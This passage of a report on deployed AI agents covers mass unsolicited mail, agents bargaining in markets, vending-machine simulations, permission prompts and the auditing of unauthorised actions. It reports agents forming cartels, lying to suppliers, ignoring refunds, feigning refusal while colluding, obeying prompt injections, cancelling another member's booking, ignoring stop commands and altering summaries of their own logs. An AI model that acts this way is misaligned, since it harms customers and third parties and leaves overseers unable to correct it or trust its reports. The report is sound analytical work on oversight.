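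If the sender spent five minutes writing each email by hand, at the same $30 an hour, each would cost $2.50. The mailing would then pay for itself only if at least one recipient in eight bought something, so the sender would have to choose recipients carefully. With an agent, one buyer in a thousand is enough. The effort of writing was an unintended safeguard that used to protect people from most of this mail.

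An accusation also takes less effort to make than to answer. Rathbun researched, wrote and published its attack within about two hours, with almost no effort from its operator, whereas Shambaugh had to establish what was false and persuade strangers to read his answer.

### Checks before a message goes out

Willison's main objection to the Village's emails was that no person had reviewed them. Requiring a person to approve every draft would help even if the reviewer never rejected one. Reading 500 drafts at a minute each would cost the sender another $250, which would make the mailing unprofitable. The sender would have to write to fewer people and choose them more carefully.

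The reviewer must be willing to do the job, though. Rathbun's operator could have intervened whenever the agent reported a comment, but told it not to ask. The check must also cover every way the agent can reach people, including blog posts, comments and web forms, because restricting only its email account would not have protected Shambaugh.

A deployer can also allow its agents to write only to people who have agreed to hear from them. This rule protects people's time better than any other here. The Village's agents moved toward it after the complaints and built a prototype of an opt-in platform. People don't have to give consent individually. Matplotlib, for example, publishes a contribution policy that sets out which offers the project will consider, and an agent can check such a page before it writes.

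Requiring consent works less well for public posts. Nobody agrees in advance to a personal attack, but a restaurant shouldn't be able to veto a bad review either. For a post about a named person, it is more sensible to require somebody other than the agent to check the facts and take responsibility for publishing it.

Volume limits can reduce the harm from mass mailings. If the sender in the example could write to only 20 people, the recipients would lose a total of $10 worth of time instead of $250. The limit has to apply to the operator rather than to each agent, since otherwise an operator could have 25 agents send 20 emails each. A volume limit would not have helped Pike or Shambaugh, because a single email infuriated Pike and a single post attacked Shambaugh.

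### Contact names and AI labels

A named human contact gives the recipient someone who can stop the agent, correct a post or answer for the damage. But publishing the operator's name is risky. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of Rathbun's operator but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A platform could avoid that risk by verifying the operator's identity, keeping it private and forwarding complaints. That would help only if the operator had to respond, and the platform could suspend the agent's account if they didn't.

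A label saying that an AI wrote the message prevents one kind of deception, but it doesn't make the message welcome. Pike was furious about the email he received, even though its subject line began "From AI, Public" and a notice at the end said that he was dealing with an AI system and that the Village publishes its conversations by default. A label in the subject line does at least let people delete such messages unread or filter them out automatically.

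Senders may then have a reason to leave the label off. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* includes an email from an agent that always declared itself an AI. The agent reported that websites blocked it just as they blocked bots that said nothing. Websites could reduce that incentive by giving labelled agents slow, limited access, such as through a separate contact form. As with Mona's emails, the label is more reliable if the email system adds it, though an agent that can open new accounts, like the one in AISI's test, could still get round this.

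### When an agent may write first

A complete ban on unsolicited contact would rule out a lot of ordinary business. Companies find suppliers by writing to strangers, and people write to landlords about flats and to venues about dates. The Village's agents could not have looked for a room for *Resonance* without emailing venues they had never contacted before. Nadia's agent might need to ask a shop whether it takes returns. Open-source software also depends on strangers offering code, and matplotlib objected to the kind of contributor, not to the unsolicited offer.

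These recipients usually publish an address because they want enquiries, which may bring them a customer. Pike had left his address in a technical record, the agent needed nothing he could provide, and he gained nothing from reading the email. A deployer could reasonably let an agent send one message, without follow-ups, to an address that the recipient has published for that kind of enquiry. Any other message would need a person's approval first.

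Even useful enquiries can become a burden when they take no effort to send. If every customer's agent asked 50 venues for a quote, where a person would have asked three, the venues would have to answer about 17 times as many enquiries for the same number of bookings. Limiting how many venues an agent may contact for one job could reduce that load and still leave the agent plenty of choice. Some venues might also start charging a small fee for a quote and deducting it from the bill, so that customers would pay only for the quotes they didn't accept.

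## Agents that bargain and compete with other agents

A venue that gets 17 times as many enquiries could have its own agent answer them. Customers' agents could then ask about details that no website lists, without taking up anyone's time. Nadia's agent might ask twenty shops whether they would take a present back after a month, though Nadia would be unlikely to phone them all herself. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) expect conversations that take so little effort to benefit both buyers and sellers.

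When a second agent replaces a human counterparty, it removes a person who might have noticed a mistake. That person would have to read the message before agreeing to a deal, and might question anything odd. Two agents can agree on a price in seconds, so nobody has time to review the deal unless someone builds in a pause. The price also depends on which model bargains better, and the person with the weaker model may never find out.

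### Sixty-nine people and a broken bike

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Everyone started with $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

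The agents traded in a Slack channel. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, nobody could step in, and the agents could not consult their users. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants could watch Runs A and B, but did not know how they differed or which run's deals would be honoured. After participants completed a survey, Anthropic told them it would honour the deals from Run A, and they brought in their things and swapped them.

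The agents in Run A struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some results were odd. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a mistake it could have avoided by asking him a single question. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place.

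In Runs B and C, people with the stronger model completed about two more deals each, on average. For 44 items that Opus sold in one of these runs and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more. Across all four runs, after allowing for differences between the items, Anthropic found that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are about a fifth of the median price, which was $12.

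One of the sales was a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of repair. When Opus represented the seller, Celine, it asked for $75. The agent for Rowan, a colleague, pointed out the condition of the tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. In another run, Haiku, the weaker model, sold the same bike to Rowan for $38. That price would have left Celine with $27 less and saved Rowan the same amount. Anthropic picked this sale as an illustration, and the gap is more than seven times the $3.64 average.

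A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $35 when Haiku was. The difference began with the opening price. Haiku asked for $40 and let the buyer bargain it down, while Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid it up.

If Anthropic had honoured the run with the $38 sale, Celine would have known only that her old, broken bike had sold for $38, which sounds reasonable. Participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher.

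Some participants may still have been able to tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant on the usual statistical test. Someone might also prefer a run with worse prices because it included something they really wanted. But the participants compared all four sets of results, whereas a customer in a real market would see only one.

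Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but this was almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this result and a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

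The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, partly with Anthropic's money, so few of them had much reason to cheat. Cheating would probably be more common in a market that included companies.

### Simulated restaurants and the first offer

Anthropic varied only the model, but the researchers who built Magentic Marketplace, most of them at Microsoft, also varied how the market worked. They invented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one.

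Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by how much better off it left the customer. A purchase that met every requirement scored twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. A purchase that missed any requirement counted as a loss of the full price paid. Suppose a customer wants tacos, which cost $10 on average, and an outdoor table. Paying $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 20 − 9 = 11. Paying $7 at one without it scores −7, so a good agent has to ask about the seating before it compares prices.

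When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well as possible. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models of 2025 still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking its amenities.

Longer lists made the choices worse. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it might have done better in normal use. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini contacted them all, but this did not improve its results.

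The agents were also too quick to accept. They took the first offer in 60 to 100% of cases and seldom took the third. This preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, but even then it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but a business that knows customers' agents behave this way will gain more from answering faster than from cutting its price.

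The market operator could remove most of this advantage by holding the offers for a minute and then delivering them together in random order. The customer would barely notice the delay.

Some businesses in the simulation also lied in their descriptions. They claimed awards, made up reviews, warned of food poisoning at other restaurants or included prompt injections. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the business that used them. A customer with a weaker model can therefore lose out to dishonest businesses as well as to better bargainers.

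The researchers controlled everything else, so these tests are good evidence that the length of the list and the order of offers changed what the models chose. The tests are a poor guide to how much real customers would lose, because the menus were invented, customers never returned, and restaurants could lie without harming their reputations. Developers have since released newer models, which may handle long lists better.

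### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, which gives it time to make money, deceive people and face complaints. It starts with $500 and one machine, which costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business. Under its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

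Vending-Bench Arena is a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three models tested in September 2026 and compares them with Claude Opus 5, which held the record in July.

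| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Price agreements in the Arena | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied about prices and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented cheaper quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Lied about prices and hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None, after considering collusion about 30 times | Invented past prices |

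According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, $15,515, and never lied. An agent can therefore do very well in this test without deceiving anyone. GPT-6 Sol earned over 50% more than Opus 5.5 for less than a quarter of the computing fees, so people with less money may not always end up with the worse bargainer.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead earlier in the year with a lower balance, just over $8,000, and formed a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

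### A price floor of $2.15

In July 2026 Andon Labs put Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the Arena together. The agents wrote to each other under human pseudonyms, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports. They knew the others were AIs, but not which models.

According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle for less than $2.15. Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once the other sellers had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

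The cut reduced its margin on each sale from 65 cents to 64. If three machines share 30 sales a day equally, each earns $6.50 a day while the agreement holds. An agent that undercuts the others by a cent could take all 30 sales and earn $19.20 a day until they notice. In the simulation, Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Customers were then paying only a cent less than the cartel price, so they gained little from the end of the agreement.

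GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken it first. Management accepted complaints throughout but never acted on any.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also started a wholesale business, offered competitors discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. An owner who checked only its balance, which was a record high, would have had no reason to suspect any of this.

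### Suppliers and refunds

Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 lied by that standard. It reduced the prices it had paid one distributor by about a fifth and sent the list to a new supplier, claiming it had been paying those prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks.

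In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1. It then lied to a second supplier, saying that it was already paying $1, and the second supplier matched that price. A person approving the order would have seen a good price, but would have needed the earlier invoices and the email to discover the lie.

Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Opus 5 never lied to customers directly, but it deliberately ignored refund requests that it should have paid. The scoring encourages this, because every refund reduces the balance. Andon Labs lists price, season and weather among the factors that affect sales, but does not mention how the machine has treated earlier customers. In a real shop, an ignored customer might ask for a chargeback or tell other people to stay away.

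So the simulation is informative about what these models will do when profit is the only stated goal and nobody enforces any rules, but it is a poor guide to how well they would run a business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents compete to make real profits from their own business ideas. Eight of the businesses it lists had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. Luna's shop also lost money.

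### Whether the agents were only playing

The models knew that they were in a simulation, so they may have treated lying to a supplier as an acceptable move in a game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, thinks models have gone from not realising they were AIs to having a good grasp of their situation.

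Petersson of Andon Labs accepts that the conditions were artificial but does not think the results should be dismissed for that reason. He argues that people usually know whether they are playing a game, and that nobody has shown that current models do. AISI's test supports his point, because the agent may not have understood that the maintainer was a real person.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave better than usual if it expects someone to read the results. Claude Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation and still objected to price-fixing, calling it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. It then pursued the same end anyway, under the name "market stabilization".

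The objection is strongest against using these results to predict how often agents would cheat. It applies less to Project Deal, where the agents bargained over real belongings that people wanted to sell. Emails from agents that buy stock for real shops would provide better evidence. For example, someone could compare the prices Luna has quoted to new suppliers with its past invoices.

### What an owner's approval would miss

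If each machine in the Arena had had an owner who had to approve its prices, GPT-5.6 Sol's owner would have seen a bottle that cost $1.50 on sale for $2.15 and had no reason to object. An owner who also read the emails would have found the agreement, but would have profited from it. Customers, who lose from a cartel, would have had no say in the approval.

The person who approves an unfair bargain may be the one who loses by it. If Haiku had asked Celine to approve the $38 sale, she would have needed to know what similar bikes sold for, or what a better agent would have got, to judge it. Her approval would have been more useful for things she knew and her agent didn't. The man with two snowboards, for example, would have rejected the second one immediately because he knew he already had one.

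The market's operator has the information that Celine lacks, because it sees every listing, offer and price. Anthropic could compare its models because it ran the same market four times. An ordinary operator can't rerun its market, but with thousands of sales of similar goods it could show the people on both sides the usual price before a deal becomes final. It could also check whether users of certain models regularly do worse, and look for sellers whose prices move together. However, an operator that takes a commission may not mind high prices, and it can ignore complaints, as the Arena's management did.

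A competition authority doesn't earn a commission, and it can demand records from several companies at once. It is needed most where there is no operator, as with competing machines on a public street. Investigators could easily have proved the $2.15 floor from the agents' emails. Fable 5 is a harder case. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between sellers, but a seller that only watches its competitors and matches their prices usually breaks no rule. Investigators who read the emails would find an exemplary refusal, and would need the agent's notes or reasoning to learn more.

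They could also put a copy of the agent in a simulated market and change its competitors' prices to see how it responds, which is impossible with a human manager. They would have to allow for the possibility that the copy might recognise the test. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the company changed models, since Opus 5 took part in cartels in all of its Arena games and its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in none.

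## Permission settings and approval prompts in personal agents

Participants in Project Deal instructed their agents in one short interview, and after that nobody could step in. Commercial personal agents give users more control. Users choose which accounts the agent can open, which actions need their approval each time, and which can go ahead without it. These choices are easy to get wrong, because tapping a button may authorize much more than the user intended.

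### How an agent gets permission

The user first connects accounts to the agent. Garbage Day's *Am I too boring to need an AI agent?* describes how Muse, when opened and asked what it could do, immediately requested permission to read from and write to the writer's Google services. Read access lets an agent look through an inbox or calendar, and write access lets it send, change and delete things. The writer couldn't think of a task worth the risk of a deleted file or an invented email, and gave up.

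Users and companies may later disagree about what access an agent was given. Lautier reports in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* that Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse's Mac app had copied more than 187,000 rows of his message database after he had refused it access to his messages. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that, for this to happen, a user would have to switch on both an Apple setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse, the Los Angeles Times reports. Aten said he had granted neither permission. In October Apple announced new macOS controls because agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it.

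After a user connects an account, the agent may still have to ask before it acts. Muse's supervisor, Sentinel, can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios. Emails and purchases both need the user's approval, PPC Land reports.

An approval prompt may let the user agree once or always. If the user picks "always", the software allows later actions of the same kind without asking. The user can also give the agent standing instructions in ordinary language, such as "never sell the bike for less than $50". As with a budget written into the model's prompt, nothing outside the model enforces these instructions.

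### The sale of Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. One was a Logitech keyboard priced at C$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which draws on screenshots that Robb posted. He had entered his building's address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to message buyers, he chose "Allow Always".

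A buyer got in touch, and Muse agreed to sell the keyboard for C$10. It gave him the address and told him that he could not meet the seller elsewhere, Lautier reports. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening. He arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. He also sent a photograph of the entrance, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. At 9:27 his account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

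About an hour later, Muse told Robb. By then it had apologised to the buyer in his name and offered to complete the sale another day.

Reports differ on the price. Mint writes that Muse accepted $600 for the keyboard, and mentions an error in how the price was displayed. But Robb complained that day of "a lowball price", in a post that Daily Pakistan reproduces, and $600 would have been far more than the C$15 he had listed the keyboard for. Mint may have confused the keyboard with something else he was selling. The Los Angeles Times reports that Muse suggested Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item, and Meta acknowledged that error.

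Meta at first doubted the story. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote on X that whenever the company had looked into similar reports, it had found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale before the buyer turned up (Infobae's *La IA Muse de Meta dio la dirección de un usuario* (2026) quotes both). He then reviewed the records with Meta and learned that his "Allow Always" approval had covered a reply template containing his address. He had assumed that Muse would ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Singleton said the review found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said Meta would make the prompt clearer.

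Robb and Singleton can both be right. The controls probably worked as Meta had built them, and Robb never knowingly agreed to have a stranger at his door. But "Marketplace messages" is far too broad a category for one permission. It covers replies about whether the keyboard has a number pad, which do little harm if they are wrong, as well as a reply that accepts C$10 and tells the buyer where to come, which commits Robb to a sale and a meeting and discloses his address. Muse had to ask before sending an email, but it could do all of this through Marketplace without asking, because the permission depended on where the message went rather than on what it committed Robb to.

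A single prompt at the point of sale, showing the price, address and time, would have prevented most of these problems and still spared Robb the routine questions. It would not have stopped the false "I'm here" message. Muse later recommended changing the automatic replies so that they no longer claimed Robb was at home without checking.

Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without asking him, and Muse said it would comply. But this rule still relied on the agent following instructions, and Muse had just gone below a price he had set. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which is a more reliable remedy.

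### A place on a gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, wanted an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He used OpenClaw with one of Anthropic's Claude models. The agent found that the gym's booking software barely checked users' permissions, so it could reserve places weeks before booking opened, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place, and the test removed the first person on the list. Bird told the agent to put that person back, but it couldn't.

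Bird had asked a question, and the sensible answer was "only by taking someone else's place". Nobody had told the agent that trying something out can be as harmful as doing it. A person with a similar idea might have tried it on their own booking first.

It's hard to see which permission setting Bird should have chosen differently. He had given the agent access to a booking system, and a setting such as "allow changes to my bookings" would have seemed sufficient. The gym's software should have prevented one member from cancelling another's place, whoever sent the request. Since it didn't, the only remaining safeguard would have been a rule in the agent's software to ask before taking any action for the first time.

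### An inbox and a stop command

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked for exactly that kind of caution. In February 2026 she described on X how she had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without asking. (Axios describes the loss as files on her Mac, but Yue's own posts were about email.)

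Yue saw this on her phone and sent several messages telling the agent to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer and shut it down there.

She said the real inbox was too large for the model's context window, so the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process, much as Luna's handbook was. If so, the approval step had existed only as a sentence in a conversation, and nothing in the email account required the agent to wait once that sentence was gone.

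Her stop commands had a similar weakness, because they were further messages for the agent to process when it was already partway through a job. A stop button should act on the software that carries out the model's commands, or on the account itself, so that the next deletion fails even if the model has not processed the message or misinterprets it. It should also work from a phone, since users of personal agents are often away from the computer. Even a perfect stop button would have saved only the emails the agent had not yet deleted.

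### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt takes up someone's time whether or not anything is wrong, and it helps only if the agent is about to make a mistake and the reviewer notices. Suppose p is the chance that an action is a mistake, L is the loss if the mistake goes ahead, d is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and c is the value of the time that asking takes up.

Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays c and still suffers from the mistakes that the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − d) × p × L on average. Asking is therefore better when c + (1 − d) × p × L is less than p × L, or more simply when

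d × p × L > c.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of purchases like Nadia's $40 present wrong, and a wrong present is a complete loss. Answering a prompt takes Nadia 30 seconds, which costs $0.25 at $30 an hour. If she catches every mistake, each prompt saves 1 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.80 on average, more than the cost of her time. If she mostly taps "yes" out of habit and catches only one mistake in five, it saves 0.2 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.16, and she would be better off without the prompt. She would need to catch about 31% of the mistakes to break even.

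How many mistakes she catches depends partly on how often the agent prompts her. Suppose it takes 20 actions a day, each again with a 2% chance of error, and a mistake would lose her $5 on 18 of them and $200 on the other two. If it prompts her about all 20 and she catches only a fifth of the mistakes, the prompts save $1.96 a day and cost $5. If it prompts her only about the two large ones and she reads them carefully enough to catch four-fifths of the mistakes, the prompts save $6.40 and cost $0.50. The second arrangement leaves her nearly $9 a day better off than the first.

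Choosing "always" on an approval prompt is tempting because the user is looking at the first reply, which is probably fine. It is often a poor choice because the permission also covers later replies. If an agent sends 50 replies and each has a 2% chance of a serious mistake, there is about a 64% chance that at least one contains one.

The formula doesn't account for reviewers rejecting good purchases by mistake, or for sales lost to delay when a buyer goes elsewhere while the seller is asleep. Nobody knows p very precisely for a new kind of task. An agent's developer could estimate it from complaints and refunds, but would miss errors that users never noticed.

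### Losses that fall on other people

The rule fails if L includes only the user's own loss. When Bird's agent removed the person at the front of the waiting list, Bird lost nothing and gained a place. His L was at most zero, so d × p × L could never exceed c, and an agent following the rule would not ask even if it was certain to do wrong.

Suppose the place was worth $20 to the person who lost it, and that one such attempt in ten would make somebody lose a place. If we count that person's loss, a prompt that Bird always read carefully would prevent an average loss of $2 for $0.25 of his time, so under the rule the agent should now ask.

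Including everyone's losses doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will care about them. Bird tried to undo the removal, so he would probably have refused it if asked. A more selfish member would have approved it, just as an owner in the vending simulation might have approved the cartel's price. For such a reviewer, d is close to zero however clear the prompt is. It would be better for the software to block such an action outright than to ask a person who profits from it.

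Counting the buyer's loss also changes whether a prompt would be worth showing in Robb's sale. The price cut cost Robb C$5, so with a 2% chance of error even a perfect reviewer would save him only C$0.10 per prompt on average. The buyer drove for half an hour and waited for 23 minutes. At C$30 an hour, that time was worth C$26.50, more than twice the price of the keyboard. With the buyer's loss included, a prompt would save C$0.63 on average and be worth showing. This estimate omits the disclosure of the address, which could have mattered far more than the money. Robb told the Associated Press that the outcome could have been much worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

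In a test, Mia Sato of The Verge asked Meta's Muse to put ten items from the resale site The RealReal in a cart, though she did not intend to buy them. The site holds an item for 20 minutes, and each time the holds ran out, Muse put the items back in the cart. Nobody else could buy them for hours, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). Muse asks before it spends money, but Sato never spent any, so that safeguard could not protect other shoppers. The site could protect them by limiting how often one account may hold the same item.

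### How people respond to prompts

Meta's executives gave no figures for the reflexive approval they described to Axios. Some of the best measurements come from programmers' use of coding agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks before many actions. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

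Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the study didn't follow a random group of people, and those who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more to begin with.

It would be risky to expect the same from people who use an agent to shop or sell. A programmer is usually at the screen and can often restore an earlier version of the code. Robb was out of the house, and no one can take back an address once a buyer has read it. Someone who switches off prompts and then closes the app is no longer approving the agent's actions or watching them.

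Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the prompts they see. Those users may be rubber-stamping, but even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only 2% were mistakes. One can't estimate d from an approval rate without also knowing how many of the requests deserved refusal. A company could estimate d by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request, such as a present addressed to the wrong town, and counting how many people reject it. It would have to cancel any test requests that people approved, and it couldn't run these tests very often without making users distrust every prompt.

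In Shimizu and colleagues' study, people role-playing as shoppers judged a handful of cases with the details in front of them. Their answers are good evidence that people want to be asked, but are little help in predicting how carefully the same people would read a long series of prompts.

### Comparing the remedies

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each of four common remedies would have prevented the harm in the three cases.

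| Remedy | Robb's sale | Bird's booking | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for irreversible acts | Yes, if sharing an address counts | Only if unfamiliar actions also trigger a prompt | Yes, if software enforces the prompt |
| Permissions that expire | No, unless they expired within hours | No | No |
| Spending caps | No | No | No |
| Plain summaries in prompts | Probably | Probably, if the agent had to ask | No, because the agent never asked |

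Prompting only for irreversible acts follows most directly from the rule, since L is largest where nobody can undo the damage. It might also require few prompts. In its study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its models were irreversible. But Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and much of the work was programming. An agent that mostly writes to strangers would take irreversible actions much more often.

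The designer also has to decide which actions go on the list. Payments and deletions are obvious candidates, and Robb's case shows that accepting an offer and giving out a home address belong there too. Some actions can come off the list if the software makes them reversible. For example, an email program can keep deleted messages for a month, or hold an outgoing message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it.

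Expiring permissions address a different problem, that people forget what they allowed. They would not have helped Robb, because things went wrong within a day of his putting Muse in charge. Tying a permission to a job often makes more sense than tying it to a date. For example, permission to answer questions about a keyboard could end when the keyboard is sold. If permissions expire too quickly, the agent has to keep asking for them, and the user may start approving requests without reading them.

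A spending cap works even when nobody is paying attention, but it was no help in these cases because none of the agents overspent. A seller needs a minimum price that the software checks before the agent accepts an offer. This check would have caught Muse's $100 error on Robb's other item. It would still have allowed the keyboard sale if Robb's minimum was C$10 or lower, and it would not have kept his address private.

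Plain summaries make the remaining prompts more useful by raising d. Robb agreed to let Muse send Marketplace messages, but he would probably have hesitated if the prompt had read, "Muse will accept offers, give buyers your home address and arrange pickups without asking you." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but he would have needed to read it only once. The software should also fill in the actual address and price, because a general warning about "personal information" is easy to ignore.

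The summary, like the audit trail, should come from the software's records rather than from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably also describe it wrongly.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took up the same issue when Muse launched there in November 2026. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), it reminded Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The wider public includes people like Robb's buyer, who never saw a permission screen. According to SMARTmania, Robb has proposed labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". With that label, a buyer who found the building locked would at least know that no person had told him the seller was at home.

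## How unauthorised actions are discovered and reported

Yue caught her agent deleting emails because she happened to see it on her phone. Usually nobody is watching when an agent exceeds its authority, so someone has to find out later from the records. The agent writes some of those records itself and may leave out the unauthorised action.

### Five records of one purchase

Suppose Nadia's agent can't find a good present for under $40. It buys a $60 one, puts $38 on her card and pays the rest with a gift card code that her sister emailed her for safekeeping. The table lists what Nadia could check afterwards, starting with the record that depends most on the agent's honesty.

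| Record | Who writes it | Dependence on the agent's honesty | What Nadia would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent, for its user | Complete | "Present ordered, $38 charged to your card" |
| Recorded reasoning | The agent, as it works | Large | Probably that it considered using the gift card |
| Action log | The scaffolding | Small, if the agent can't edit the log | That it entered the code at the checkout |
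| Counterparty's complaint | The shop | Small, unless the agent deceived the shop | Nothing, because the shop got its $60 |
| Account statement | The bank | Almost none | That the shop charged $38 |

Recorded reasoning is the text many models write to work out what to do before they act. It often reveals more than the final report, but the model writes it too and may leave something out. The log is better evidence because software records each command as it runs. The log must be kept where the agent cannot access it, as AISI's test showed.

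A summary of an agent's log is less reliable if the agent wrote it. OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An overseer who read those summaries instead of the full log would have been misled.

The bank statement is the hardest record for an agent to falsify, but in this example it looks normal. Nadia would probably find out when her sister tried to use the gift card.

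### A fee paid from a stranger's account

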